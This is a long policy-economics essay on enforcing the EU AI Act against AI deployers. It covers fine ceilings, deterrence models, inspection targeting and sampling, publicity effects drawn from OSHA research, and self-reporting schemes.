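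The penalty needed also depends on attitudes to risk. Becker showed that making a punishment rarer but proportionally heavier strengthens its deterrent effect on people who dislike risk and weakens it on people who enjoy risk. The owner of a twelve-person firm who has put all his savings into it probably fears a 1% chance of ruin more than the average cost would suggest, if he thinks about it at all. An owner who has never heard of anyone being inspected may put the chance at zero. Becker cites research on seven serious crimes in the United States in which the likelihood of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of the punishment, though research on crimes such as burglary and car theft is only a loose guide to how personnel departments behave. The €4 million is the penalty needed to deter a firm that weighs the expected penalty against the gain from breaking the law, and many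 firms obey the law without making that calculation.

### What the AI Act allows

Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines for deployers and providers of AI systems. The cap is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including breaches of the deployer's duties in Article 26, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority false information. The higher figure applies to large companies, and the lower applies to small and medium-sized firms, broadly those with fewer than 250 staff and a turnover of up to €50 million.

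With a 1% chance of a fine each year and no other losses, the 3% ceiling works out as follows:

| Annual turnover | Highest possible fine | Largest yearly compliance cost it can outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| €2 million | €60,000 | €600 |
| €10 million | €300,000 | €3,000 |
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15,000 |
| €200 million | €15 million | €150,000 |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €600,000 |

The highest fine for a firm with a turnover of €10 million is less than a tenth of the €4 million. To make that fine outweigh a saving of €40,000, the authority would have to inspect 27% of its deployers every year, which would take about 530 inspectors. Complying may well cost a small firm less than €40,000, but it is unlikely to cost as little as €3,000 if it takes any staff time.

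The maximum fines are high enough for large companies, but authorities can impose lower ones. Under Article 99, they must consider the gravity and duration of a breach, the size of the firm and any earlier fines. Few officials would impose €4 million for a first offence involving poorly supervised CV software.

Firms slightly above the small-firm limit may also get gentler treatment. In 2025 the European Commission proposed special consideration on penalties for "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small-firm definition but have fewer than 750 staff. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, supports extending small firms' concessions to them "where appropriate". Under the small-firm rule, a mid-cap with turnover of €100 million would face a maximum fine of €3 million instead of €15 million.

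### Why fines cannot simply go up

Very high fines look attractive in Becker's model because inspectors cost money, whereas a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. If firms respond only to the expected penalty, a government can halve inspections, double the fine and get the same compliance for less money. At the extreme, it would employ almost no inspectors and impose ruinous fines on the few offenders they caught. Becker suggested that such savings might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished offenders harshly but caught few of them.

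A firm can't pay more than it owns, which limits how much a larger fine can deter it. A company with assets of €200,000 would lose no more from a €4 million fine than from a €200,000 one. If it has a 1% chance of being caught each year, either fine has an expected cost of €2,000 a year. The owners of a limited company can also close it and start another to avoid paying.

Severe punishments may also make judges and juries unwilling to convict, as Becker noted. If quadrupling a fine makes courts convict a quarter as often, the expected penalty doesn't change. This seems a real danger with the AI Act's vaguer duties, because a judge who isn't sure what competent oversight requires will hesitate to bankrupt an employer for lacking it.

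Very high fines for small breaches also leave no room for higher fines for large ones. If a firm would be fined €4 million for missing logs and the same amount for a ranking that discriminates against women, it has no financial reason to avoid the discrimination once its logs are missing. Economists use the term marginal deterrence for the effect of penalizing worse breaches more heavily.

The size of the penalty matters most for concealment. Suppose that inspectors notice a lack of human oversight half the time, but only one time in ten if the firm has fabricated records of it. Fabrication then pays unless the total penalty is at least five times the penalty for the lack of oversight alone. The AI Act's ceilings are far too low for this. A firm with a turnover of €10 million risks €300,000 for the missing oversight and another €100,000 for false information. If inspected, it can expect to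 pay up to €150,000 if it has been honest (half of €300,000), but only up to €40,000 if it has fabricated records (a tenth of €400,000). A firm that considers only costs will therefore forge the records unless national criminal law on forgery adds a serious threat.

Delay also weakens fines. For a company that discounts future costs at 8% a year, a €4 million fine due in five years is equivalent to paying €2.7 million today. EU law gives the AI Office five years from the end of a violation to impose a penalty for the AI systems it supervises, and five more to enforce a final decision. The managers who saved money by breaking the rules may have left long before then.

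If a firm refuses an inspection or ignores an order, the AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of the firm's average daily income or turnover. For the firm with a turnover of €10 million, this is about €1,370 a day, or €500,000 over a year, which is more than the ceiling for the original violation. But the payments run only from a date that the Office sets in its decision, so they give a firm little extra reason to comply before the Office catches it.

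### The inspection game

In the deterrence condition the inspection rate is fixed, but a real regulator may change it based on what its inspectors find. Game theorists model this as an inspection game, in which the firm chooses whether to comply, the regulator chooses whether to inspect, and neither knows what the other will do.

Suppose that an inspection costs the regulator €5,000 in staff time and that it values catching a violation at €50,000, because of the harm this stops. As before, the firm saves €40,000 by violating, and an inspection reveals a violation half the time. If every firm complied, inspections would be a waste and the regulator would stop them. Firms would then start to violate, the regulator would go back to inspecting, and the firms would go back to complying. The two sides can settle only at rates that leave each of them indifferent between its two choices:

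inspection rate = cost of complying ÷ (detection rate × penalty)

share of firms violating = cost of an inspection ÷ (detection rate × value of a catch)

With a penalty of €400,000, the regulator inspects 40,000 ÷ (0.5 × 400,000) = 20% of firms, and 5,000 ÷ (0.5 × 50,000) = 20% of firms violate. If the penalty rises to €4 million, the inspection rate falls to 2%, but 20% of firms still violate, because the penalty does not appear in the second formula. At first, the higher penalty makes more firms comply. Inspectors then find few violations, so the regulator gives them other work, and some firms go back to violating when they notice that inspections have become rarer. The lasting effect of the higher penalty is that the public spends less on inspections.

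In this model, violations fall if inspections become cheaper or better at finding things. At €2,500 an inspection, only 10% of firms violate.

The surprising result about fines holds only if the regulator can inspect as often as it likes. With a penalty of €400,000, the example authority would need to make 10,000 inspections a year, ten times its capacity. Its inspectors would be fully occupied at any fine in this range, so a higher fine would not reduce their visits. A fine of €400,000 deters firms that would save up to €4,000 a year by breaking the rules, and a fine of €1 million deters those that would save up to €10,000. A visit would stop being worth its €5,000 cost only if fewer than 20% of firms were violating. For an authority this short of staff, higher fines do reduce violations, and the simple deterrence condition is the better guide.

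Higher fines can reduce violations even when the regulator is well staffed, if a law or a public promise obliges it to keep inspecting when it finds little. They also reduce violations when the existing fine is so low, below €80,000 in this example, that firms would violate even if they were sure of an inspection. If the regulator kept the fines, larger ones would give it more reason to inspect. The AI Office has no such incentive because the fines it imposes over AI systems go into the EU budget. It may, however, reclaim its supervision costs from operators that broke the rules. The calculation also changes if the regulator watches past offenders more closely, as in a well-known model by the economist Winston Harrington.

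### Evidence on fines and publicity

Research on American pollution rules suggests that fining one firm also affects others. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that violations fell substantially across a whole state after an Environmental Protection Agency inspection there ended in a fine, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. They concluded that fines work through the regulator's reputation. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2017) cites their work and a survey of 233 manufacturers, in which respondents who could recall more penalties against other firms were more likely to say they had improved their own environmental performance. The survey is weaker evidence, because managers who already care about pollution may be more likely to notice news of fines.

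If firms learn from other firms' penalties, publicising a penalty should increase its effect. Johnson tested this on OSHA, the American workplace safety agency. In May 2009, OSHA headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff ($40,000 in most regions, $45,000 in the others). The releases described the violations and went to local newspapers and the trade press. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so outsiders could not plan around it. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a workplace with penalties of $41,000 was probably much like one with $39,000, but only the first led to a press release. Johnson could therefore compare what OSHA later found at other workplaces near each of them.

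Other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of the named one had 73% fewer violations. The effect was smaller further away but persisted up to 50 kilometres, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked. Serious accidents also became rarer. The published version, *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020), estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

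Johnson explained the arithmetic in the trade magazine Safety+Health (*‘Regulation by Shaming’*, 2020). In the three years after a typical press release, OSHA inspected about 311 other workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and violations there were 30% lower. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduced later violations at the same workplace by 48%. The release therefore had the same effect as inspecting 311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48, or about 194, of those workplaces. Rounding probably explains the gap between 194 and 210. Johnson's 2017 draft, however, put the figure at "at least 40", so the exact number deserves less trust than the finding that publicity changed behaviour well beyond the named firm.

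Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with improving it. Johnson's comparison largely answers this objection, because the other influences should be much the same just above and just below the cutoff. Foulke also pointed out, fairly, that an employer with a hundred minor violations and a $5,000 penalty got no press release. The first Trump administration ended the policy.

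Publicity worked where someone could act on it. In areas with strong unions, compliance improved substantially, even at workplaces without a union, but Johnson found no improvement where unions were weak. Customers can also act, as Starbucks did when it dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised the firm's violations. Publicity seems less promising for recruitment software, because rejected applicants have no union and seldom know that software ranked them. It may work better against the companies that sell the software, because employers can buy from someone else.

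The AI Office must publish its decisions on the AI systems it supervises, including the firms' names and the penalties. If the example authority did the same for ten cases a year, and each published case was worth 40 inspections, it would gain the equivalent of 400 inspections a year, the work of 16 more inspectors. The gain would shrink if newspapers covered the cases less.

### Penalties other than fines

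A regulator can also take a product off the market. The Commission can restrict access to a general-purpose AI model, as Stan reports, and market surveillance authorities can order the withdrawal of an AI system. A provider with European sales of €200 million a year would lose about €17 million in revenue for each month off the market, more than the €15 million maximum fine it faces for most breaches. The turnover-based caps that protect small firms from large fines do not limit this loss.

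A deployer usually has less to lose. If the supermarket chain had to stop using its ranking software, its recruiters would need to read the other 27,000 applications. At five minutes each, this would take 2,250 hours, or roughly €70,000 at €30 an hour. Withdrawing software also hurts customers who have done nothing wrong. A regulator will hesitate to switch off software that thousands of employers use, and the supplier knows this.

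Losing public contracts can also cost more than a fine. EU procurement law lets public buyers exclude a bidder for grave professional misconduct, usually for up to three years. A firm with an annual turnover of €10 million, €4 million of it from public contracts at a 10% profit margin, would lose €1.2 million in profit over three years of exclusion. That is four times its maximum fine for most breaches. Exclusion would not affect a firm that doesn't sell to the state.

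### Enforcement against AI companies so far

No employer can yet have paid a fine for breaking the AI Act's high-risk rules, because the rules have been postponed. The Commission's work on general-purpose AI models had got as far as asking questions by early September 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies about safety, security and copyright.

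Privacy regulators have been fining AI companies for longer, and their experience with Clearview AI, an American firm that built a facial recognition service from photographs on the web, shows the limits of fines. The French authority fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it had complied. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and said it would investigate whether it could hold the directors personally liable.

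Personal liability is useful because it threatens the people who make the decisions, even if their company has no money or no assets within the regulator's reach. According to PolicyRisk, a US House bill, H.R. 9925, would allow up to ten years in prison for wilfully violating an emergency order about an advanced AI model. But the right person is hard to identify, because an employer today could let a subordinate take the blame, as a mill owner could in 1833, by naming a junior member of staff as the competent person who oversees its software.

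Several bills in Congress would penalize AI developers by the day. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. By early October the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote. An earlier Warner bill would impose a penalty of at least $100,000 for each day a non-compliant frontier model stays available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Biometric Update described a 2025 bill that set the minimum at $1 million a day.

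A daily penalty suits rare inspection if it runs from the start of the violation, because it keeps growing until the violation is found. At $250,000 a day, one violation could cost up to $91 million after a year. About €11,000 a day would be enough to reach, over a year, the €4 million needed to deter the deployer that saves €40,000. The bills that set a minimum penalty also rule out the token fines that Victorian magistrates preferred, although a judge who thinks $100,000 a day is too harsh can still rule for the company.

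## Choosing whom to inspect and how much to sample

A fine deters a firm only if the firm might have to pay it, and an authority can raise that chance without hiring more inspectors by choosing its inspections well. The example authority samples 1,000 of its 50,000 deployers to visit. Its inspectors then sample the records or outputs within each firm, because they cannot read 30,000 job applications in nine days.

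### How many records to check inside a firm

Suppose the instructions for the supermarket chain's software require a recruiter to open each file before the chain rejects the applicant, and the recruiters skip this for 2% of applicants. An inspector who picks one log entry at random has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong. For n entries,

chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − violation rate)^n

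Fifty entries give the inspector a 64% chance of finding a skipped review, and 150 give a 95% chance.

In practice the inspector doesn't know the violation rate, but can estimate an upper bound from a clean sample using the "rule of three". If n random checks find no violations, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This bound is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time, so (1 − rate)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small rates the logarithm of (1 − rate) is close to −rate, so n × rate ≈ 3. The upper bound is therefore about 1% after 300 clean entries and about 10% after 30.

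The size of the archive hardly affects how many entries an inspector needs to sample. Three hundred entries are about as informative about three million decisions as about 30,000. Reviewing 300 entries at five minutes each takes 25 hours, or about three of the inspector's nine days.

The formula holds only if the inspector draws the entries herself, since a firm would pick good ones, and if she recognises every violation she sees. If she notices only half of the skipped reviews, finding none in 300 entries shows only that the rate is below 2%, not 1%. A sample from the log can't include decisions the software never logged, so she should also compare the number of entries with the number of applications the chain received.

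Discrimination needs a different check, because no single applicant's ranking can prove it. If the software puts forward 10% of men and 8% of women, an inspector would need a sample of about 3,200 applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of confirming the difference. But if the chain recorded applicants' sex, a computer can count all 30,000 in seconds, so the inspector should ask for the whole file and keep sampling for checks that need a person's judgement.

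Checking fewer entries per visit lets inspectors visit more firms. If the example authority checked 150 entries per visit instead of 300, it would save 12.5 hours each time and could make about 1,230 visits a year. Suppose a tenth of deployers skip some reviews. If those deployers skip 2% of their reviews, inspectors would catch about 117 offending firms a year with the shorter visits and about 100 with the longer ones. If they skip only 0.5%, inspectors would catch 65 with the shorter visits and 78 with the longer ones. Shorter visits therefore catch more sloppy firms but miss more of the nearly compliant ones, which probably matter less.

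One argument for slow, thorough visits is that firms adapt to the inspections they expect. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of research on enforcement, describes a model in which a firm can spend money to make its violations harder to find, for instance by adding harmless parts to a plant for the inspector to walk through. In the model, more frequent visits give firms more reason to hide violations, while more thorough visits make hiding them less useful. An employer could hide violations quite cheaply by choosing software that logs very little.

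### What a random draw of firms can find

The same formulas apply to firms. If 20% of deployers are breaking a rule and inspectors miss nothing, 1,000 random visits will find about 200 of them. But suppose only 25 of the 50,000 deployers use AI to read their employees' emotions, which the Act bans. Then 1,000 random visits have about a 40% chance of reaching even one of them. If the authority found no such system in 1,000 visits, it could be confident only that fewer than 0.3% of deployers, or 150 firms, were using one.

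Random visits are a good way to measure common violations, but an authority that wants to find rare ones has to target its inspections based on predicted risk, past record or complaints.

### Evidence from workplace safety

Targeting is worthwhile only if a visit changes what a firm does, and this is hard to measure. Safety agencies tend to visit workplaces that have just had an accident. Injuries usually fall after a bad year even without an inspection, as Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the inspection's effect.

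Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not picked. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, because an inspection often leads a firm to keep fuller injury logs, which can make it look more dangerous than before. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The confidence intervals were wide, from 2% to 18% for injuries and from 8% to 51% for costs. The researchers found no sign of lost jobs or sales.

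The study's evidence is a little weaker than a true lottery would provide. The researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw but not picked, so they compared the inspected firms with others matched on industry, region and size. For this reason, a US Department of Labor review, published under the study's own title, rates the study's causal evidence as moderate. The study also measured effects only at the inspected firms, so it does not show whether other firms took more care because they feared an inspection.

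The federal agency, OSHA, ran a better lottery from 1999 to 2014 through its Site-Specific Targeting programme, which combined targeting with random selection. According to the appendix by Johnson and colleagues, OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year in hazardous industries and put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list, with about 7,000 more on a secondary one. Each local office entered the number of inspections it could manage, and software drew that many names at random from the office's part of the list. The workplaces that were not drawn were a natural comparison group for those that were.

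Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. That estimate may be too high. Under the analysis plan the researchers fixed in advance, each inspection prevented only 0.8 injuries over four years, a fall of 4% that just missed statistical significance, according to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the study. The second estimate is lower partly because it doesn't adjust for workplaces that were not randomly chosen for inspection but were inspected later. Even preventing 0.8 serious injuries is a good return on an inspection that cost OSHA about $3,400.

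The researchers then used the same data to work out what OSHA would have achieved with the same number of inspections and a different rule for choosing workplaces. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results:

| Whom OSHA inspects | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| A random draw from workplaces with high injury rates two years earlier (the actual programme) | 1.0 |
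| Workplaces with the most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 |
| Workplaces with the most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 |
| Workplaces where machine learning predicts that a visit will prevent the most injuries | 2.2 |

Most of the gain comes from a simple change, which is to average each workplace's record over four years instead of using a single year. A single year's record contains a lot of luck. A workplace that has one bad accident every twenty years goes on the list in that year, even though the inspector will find little to correct. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) called such firms "sheep in wolves' clothing". Averaging removes much of the luck, and an agency can explain the rule to an angry employer in one sentence, which it can't do with a machine-learning score.

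The fourth rule sends inspectors where their visits are expected to bring the most improvement. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) argue in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* that these are not always the workplaces with the worst records. Some dangerous firms will ignore the inspector, while some firms with middling records will fix everything within a month. In their study, however, it made little difference whether workplaces were chosen by record or by expected improvement.

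All three multiples come from calculations on old data, not from a trial, and they assume that employers would have behaved the same way under a new rule. That assumption is doubtful for any rule based on firms' own reports, because an employer that knows a high injury count brings an inspector has a reason to record fewer injuries. OSHA responded by putting some workplaces on the list each year because they had reported suspiciously few injuries or had not replied.

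*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) works out how often an authority should check each kind of report when people may lie. The authority should check an answer more often if people would save more by giving it falsely, so that no lie is more profitable than another. Suppose the example authority sent out a questionnaire, and a deployer could save €40,000 by falsely answering that it used no high-risk AI. With a penalty of €400,000, ten times the saving, the authority would have to check 10% of the firms that gave this answer to remove all profit from lying. If 20,000 firms gave it, that would take 2,000 checks, twice what the authority can do in a year.

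### Harrington's model of past offenders

In 1988 Winston Harrington offered an explanation for why many firms obey pollution rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. In his model, the regulator divides firms into an ordinary group, which it seldom inspects, and a watched group, which it inspects often. If an inspector catches an ordinary firm breaking the rules, the regulator moves that firm to the watched group. The firm can return only after an inspector finds it complying.

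Suppose the example authority inspects 20% of watched deployers a year and about 1% of the others, and fines every violator it inspects €150,000. A deployer that saves €40,000 a year by violating is now in the watched group. If it keeps violating, it can expect to pay 0.2 × €150,000 = €30,000 a year in fines. That is less than it saves, so on that comparison alone it would continue.

But complying also gives the firm a 20% chance each year of returning to the ordinary group, where it can violate again and will pay, on average, only about €1,600 a year in fines. If the firm counts each year's costs at 90% of the year before, returning is worth about €133,000 to it, and a 20% chance of returning one year from now is worth about €24,000. Complying therefore gains the firm roughly €30,000 + €24,000 = €54,000. This exceeds the €40,000 cost, so the firm complies. Economists call this extra effect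 "leverage". With these numbers, watched firms comply if doing so costs them up to about €77,000 a year. If the authority spread its inspections evenly, at 2% a year, the limit would be €3,000.

However, the firm complies only while it is watched. If all 50,000 deployers were like this one, about 2,500 would be in the watched group at any time. Each year, the authority would make 500 visits within that group and release 500 firms. It would make another 500 visits among the remaining 47,500, catch 500 violators and move them into the watched group. So 5% of deployers would comply, a small improvement over even inspection, under which none would.

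The threat of being moved to the watched group also doesn't make any firm in the ordinary group comply. The worst that can happen to a firm in the watched group is having to comply, which it would already be doing if it had obeyed from the start. Firms whose compliance costs lie between about €1,600 and €3,000 would behave worse than under even inspection, because the authority visits the ordinary group half as often. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) shows that using two groups brings no saving if the regulator wants every firm to comply all the time.

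Friesen also proposes a version that needs fewer inspections. The regulator moves firms into the watched group at random, never inspects the ordinary group, and releases firms only when it finds them complying. This avoids the inspections that Harrington's regulator uses to catch new offenders. The scheme stops working when compliance is expensive or when the regulator wants a high share of firms to comply, because even guaranteed inspection may then not be enough to deter violations. It would also be hard to defend publicly, since the regulator would be deliberately ignoring most firms.

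Harrington's result depends on the strong assumptions that an inspection always reveals whether a firm is complying, and that firms know the scheme's rules and plan far ahead. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, adds that Harrington treats all firms as identical and their costs as known, and that his results may not hold if the regulator is unsure of those costs. The regulator must also know which firms exist. Research on enforcement typically takes this for granted, as Andarge (2020) notes in a doctoral dissertation on gaps in regulators' information. If the regulator added a third group for habitual offenders that firms could never leave, even a small rate of false accusations by inspectors would eventually put every honest firm in it.

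Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on 114 students at Purdue University, who repeatedly chose whether to comply or violate and earned real money. The inspection chance was 20% in the ordinary group and 50% in the watched group, where the fine was 300 experimental dollars. In one version, complying cost 200, more than the watched group's expected fine of 150. When watched players had a 90% chance of returning to the ordinary group after passing an inspection, the model predicted that none of them would violate, but 37% of their choices were violations. When that chance was 10%, the model predicted that all of them would violate, but only 49% of their choices were violations.

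People responded to the prospect of release in the direction Harrington expected, but much less strongly. Real firms might calculate better than students, or not calculate at all. Cason and Gangadharan cite research on American paper mills, where regulators inspected offenders more often for three to six months after catching them, and on Canadian petroleum storage sites, where inspections deterred later violations only slightly.

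### Inspectors' judgement and visits fixed by law

Regulators often let inspectors choose which firms to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) suggests that this can work surprisingly well. It reports an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and 960 industrial plants. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the regulator raised inspections to the minimum frequency its own rules prescribed. Those plants became more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for breaking the pollution limits, but their average emissions did not fall significantly.

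The extra inspectors mostly found plants somewhat over the limit, and the regulator rarely imposed costly penalties on them. It reserved those penalties for plants that exceeded the limit many times over, which its officials were already finding when they chose where to inspect. The researchers estimated that visits chosen by the officials reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random visits would have.

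This looks like a contradiction of the Cal/OSHA result, where random visits did reduce injuries. But Cal/OSHA drew its names from dangerous industries, and employers there could expect a citation to cost them something. In Gujarat the additional visits had little behind them. (The same researchers ran a separate experiment in Gujarat on private auditors.)

Officials' judgement is limited by their knowledge. The Gujarat officials had years of experience with their plants, but a new AI authority will have almost no experience with deployers. Judgement can also hide favouritism, as James Stuart's leniency towards Scottish mill owners suggests.

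American law leaves mine inspectors much less choice. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 requires at least four full inspections a year of every underground mine and two of every surface mine. Mines that release a lot of explosive gas get additional spot checks, as often as every five working days for those that release the most. The budget is supposed to cover the visits Congress requires, whereas most regulators make only as many visits as their budget allows.

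In 2006 the Mine Safety and Health Administration missed required inspections at about one underground coal mine in seven, according to the Labor Department's inspector general. Even frequent inspections do not guarantee safety. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 men in 2010, although inspectors had cited the mine hundreds of times in the previous year. Guards there radioed a warning when an inspector arrived, much as lookouts did at Victorian mills. A computer error had also kept the mine off a list of possible repeat offenders, so it escaped tougher treatment.

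A fixed schedule suits a small number of very dangerous sites, and it might suit the few companies that make the most advanced AI models. Inspecting 50,000 deployers that way would cost too much.

### Why some visits must stay random

Targeting may find more violations, but an authority that targeted every visit would lose its only way of knowing how many firms break the law. Regulators tend to count a firm as compliant until somebody proves otherwise. Heyes reports that in 1979 the General Accounting Office, which audits the American government, estimated that only 3% of the pollution sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were.

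Measuring the true rate takes few visits. If the example authority picks 200 of its 1,000 visits at random and finds violations at 40 of those firms, it can estimate that 20% of all deployers are violators, give or take about 5.5 percentage points. Random visits would only modestly reduce the number of violations it finds. If it finds violations on 40% of targeted visits, it would find 400 by targeting all 1,000 visits and 360 by targeting 800 and choosing 200 at random.

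Random visits also correct a risk score that has gone wrong. Suppose the authority has inspected 900 retailers and 100 recruitment agencies, and found violations at 180 of the retailers (20%) and 40 of the agencies (40%). If it scores risk by the number of past cases, it will send inspectors back to the retailers, although a visit to an agency is twice as likely to find a violation. Using rates instead of counts fixes this mistake, but no calculation on past cases can reveal a problem in, say, private schools if no inspector has visited one.

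A badly chosen goal can also bias the score. Conversable Economist notes that the American tax authority audits many people who claim a tax credit for low earners because computers make their errors easy to prove, even though there is little money to recover. An AI authority that wanted a high success rate would similarly come to look more for missing logs and less for discriminatory rankings.

For an authority that makes only 200 visits a year among 50,000 deployers, random visits are mainly useful for measuring compliance. They do much less to deter violations, because each firm has a 0.4% chance of a visit each year, or an average of one visit every 250 years. Random selection was a stronger deterrent in OSHA's lottery, where a workplace on the list had a substantial chance of a visit.

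In its first years, an AI authority should probably choose much more than a fifth of its inspections at random. OSHA's researchers trained their models on a decade of injury records, and AI enforcement has no equivalent. Until an authority has visited a few hundred ordinary deployers, its risk scores are guesses about which firms look risky.

### What to sample when the subject is AI

An AI inspector has to decide whether to sample deployers, systems, model versions or logged decisions, and the right choice depends on the violation. A lack of human oversight is the deployer's fault, so the authority should sample deployers. A ranking that discriminates against women may be a fault in the software, and every employer that uses the software may then have it. If 1,000 inspected employers use only 50 products between them, the authority has examined a sample of 50 products. If all 50 are clean,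 the authority can conclude by the rule of three, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 6% of products are faulty.

Updates create the same problem over time. If the supplier changed the supermarket chain's software six times during the year, 300 log entries spread evenly across it include only about 50 from each version. If none of the 300 shows a violation, the inspector can conclude that the violation rate for the whole year is below 1%, but only that the rate for any one version is below 6%. An inspector who suspects a particular update should take all 300 entries from the weeks after it.

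The authority also has to decide whether every deployer counts equally. A random draw gives a chain with 30,000 applicants the same chance of a visit as a firm with twelve. Suppose 500 large employers handle half of all applications. The authority could visit each of them every two years with 250 visits a year, leaving 750 for the other 49,500 deployers, or about 1.5% of them annually. This is clearly better for applicants than an equal draw.

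All of these plans need a list of deployers to draw from. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes and concluded that effective oversight of AI will need a good way to identify whom to audit. It also found that public inspectors with limited capacity tend to start from a complaint or a rough rule about risk. An authority can do this without a full list, but it can't draw a random sample and so can't find out how typical its cases are.

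The AI Act makes it easier for authorities to identify high-risk AI products than the organisations using them. Providers must register most stand-alone high-risk systems in an EU database before selling them, but private employers generally do not have to register that they use one. An authority should therefore be able to use the database to find out which recruitment software exists, but not whether a particular supermarket chain bought it.

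To find deployers, the authority can draw a sample of products from the database, ask each supplier for its customers, and then draw a sample of those customers. The EU's general 2019 regulation on market surveillance already lets authorities demand details of a product's supply chain and distribution. This method would miss employers who paste CVs into a general chatbot, because the chatbot's supplier has no list of the customers who use it for hiring. It would also miss suppliers who wrongly decided that their product was not high-risk and left it out of the database.

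To estimate how many deployers it is missing, the authority could start from the ordinary business register, which lists nearly every company whether or not it uses AI. Suppose the register has 600,000 firms. The authority writes to 2,000 of them at random and asks whether they use any software, including chatbots, to rank or reject job applicants. If 1,600 reply and 8% of those say yes, the country has about 48,000 deployers of such software, plus or minus 8,000. The true number is probably higher, because firms with something to hide may be less likely to reply, and some that answer no will not know what their personnel software does.

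## Getting reports from firms, insiders and the public

Sending a questionnaire to 2,000 firms costs far less than inspecting them, but it identifies only the deployers that answer honestly. Most of what a small authority can learn without a visit has a similar weakness. The information must come from the firm that broke the rule, its employees or the people it harmed, and any of them may have reasons to keep quiet or not know that anything is wrong.

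### Charging less for a confession

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* how a regulator can get offenders to report themselves without weakening deterrence. A firm that reports its own violation pays a fixed sum slightly below the expected penalty for staying silent, which is the full fine multiplied by the usual chance of an inspection. Firms then have a reason to report, but breaking the rule still costs them almost as much as before.

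Suppose the example authority fines violators €400,000. It inspects 2% of deployers a year and notices a violation half the time, so a violator's expected penalty is €4,000 a year. It offers a reduced fine of €3,900 to any firm that reports itself. If 10,000 of the 50,000 deployers are violating and all of them accept, inspectors can keep the expected penalty at €4,000 by visiting 2% of the other 40,000, which takes 800 visits instead of 1,000. If the authority still made 1,000 visits, the inspection rate among those 40,000 firms would rise to 2.5% and the expected penalty to €5,000, so it could charge firms that report themselves nearly €5,000.

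The offer also replaces the risk of a large fine with a fixed payment. The owner of a small firm would probably rather pay €3,900 than run a 1% risk of a €400,000 fine.

The saving in staff time is modest, however. At €5,000 a visit, 200 fewer visits save €1 million, or €100 for each of the 10,000 firms that reported. Kaplow and Shavell point out that the authority must process a report and collect a payment from every violator, instead of only from the few it catches. The scheme costs more than it saves if this work costs more than about €100 a firm, which pays for less than an hour and a half of an inspector's time. The authority inspects so rarely that it was already spending little on these firms. It mainly gains a list of 10,000 violators, when its inspectors would have found 100.

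Self-reporting works only if the discount is very large. If the authority only halved the fine, a firm would have to pay €200,000 to avoid an expected penalty of €4,000, and no sensible firm would come forward. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small. Article 99 of the AI Act tells authorities to consider whether a firm reported its own breach, but it sets no discount, and few officials would want to defend the 99% discount needed here.

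A bigger difficulty is that the model treats an offence as a single act that is over by the time the firm reports it, while some violations are still going on. A deployer that saves €40,000 a year by not overseeing its software would presumably have to start overseeing it after confessing, and so lose that saving. Staying silent costs it only €4,000 a year on average, so it would not confess even if the authority charged nothing for a report. Self-reporting is therefore better suited to past incidents and mistakes that are cheap to correct than to violations that make money every year.

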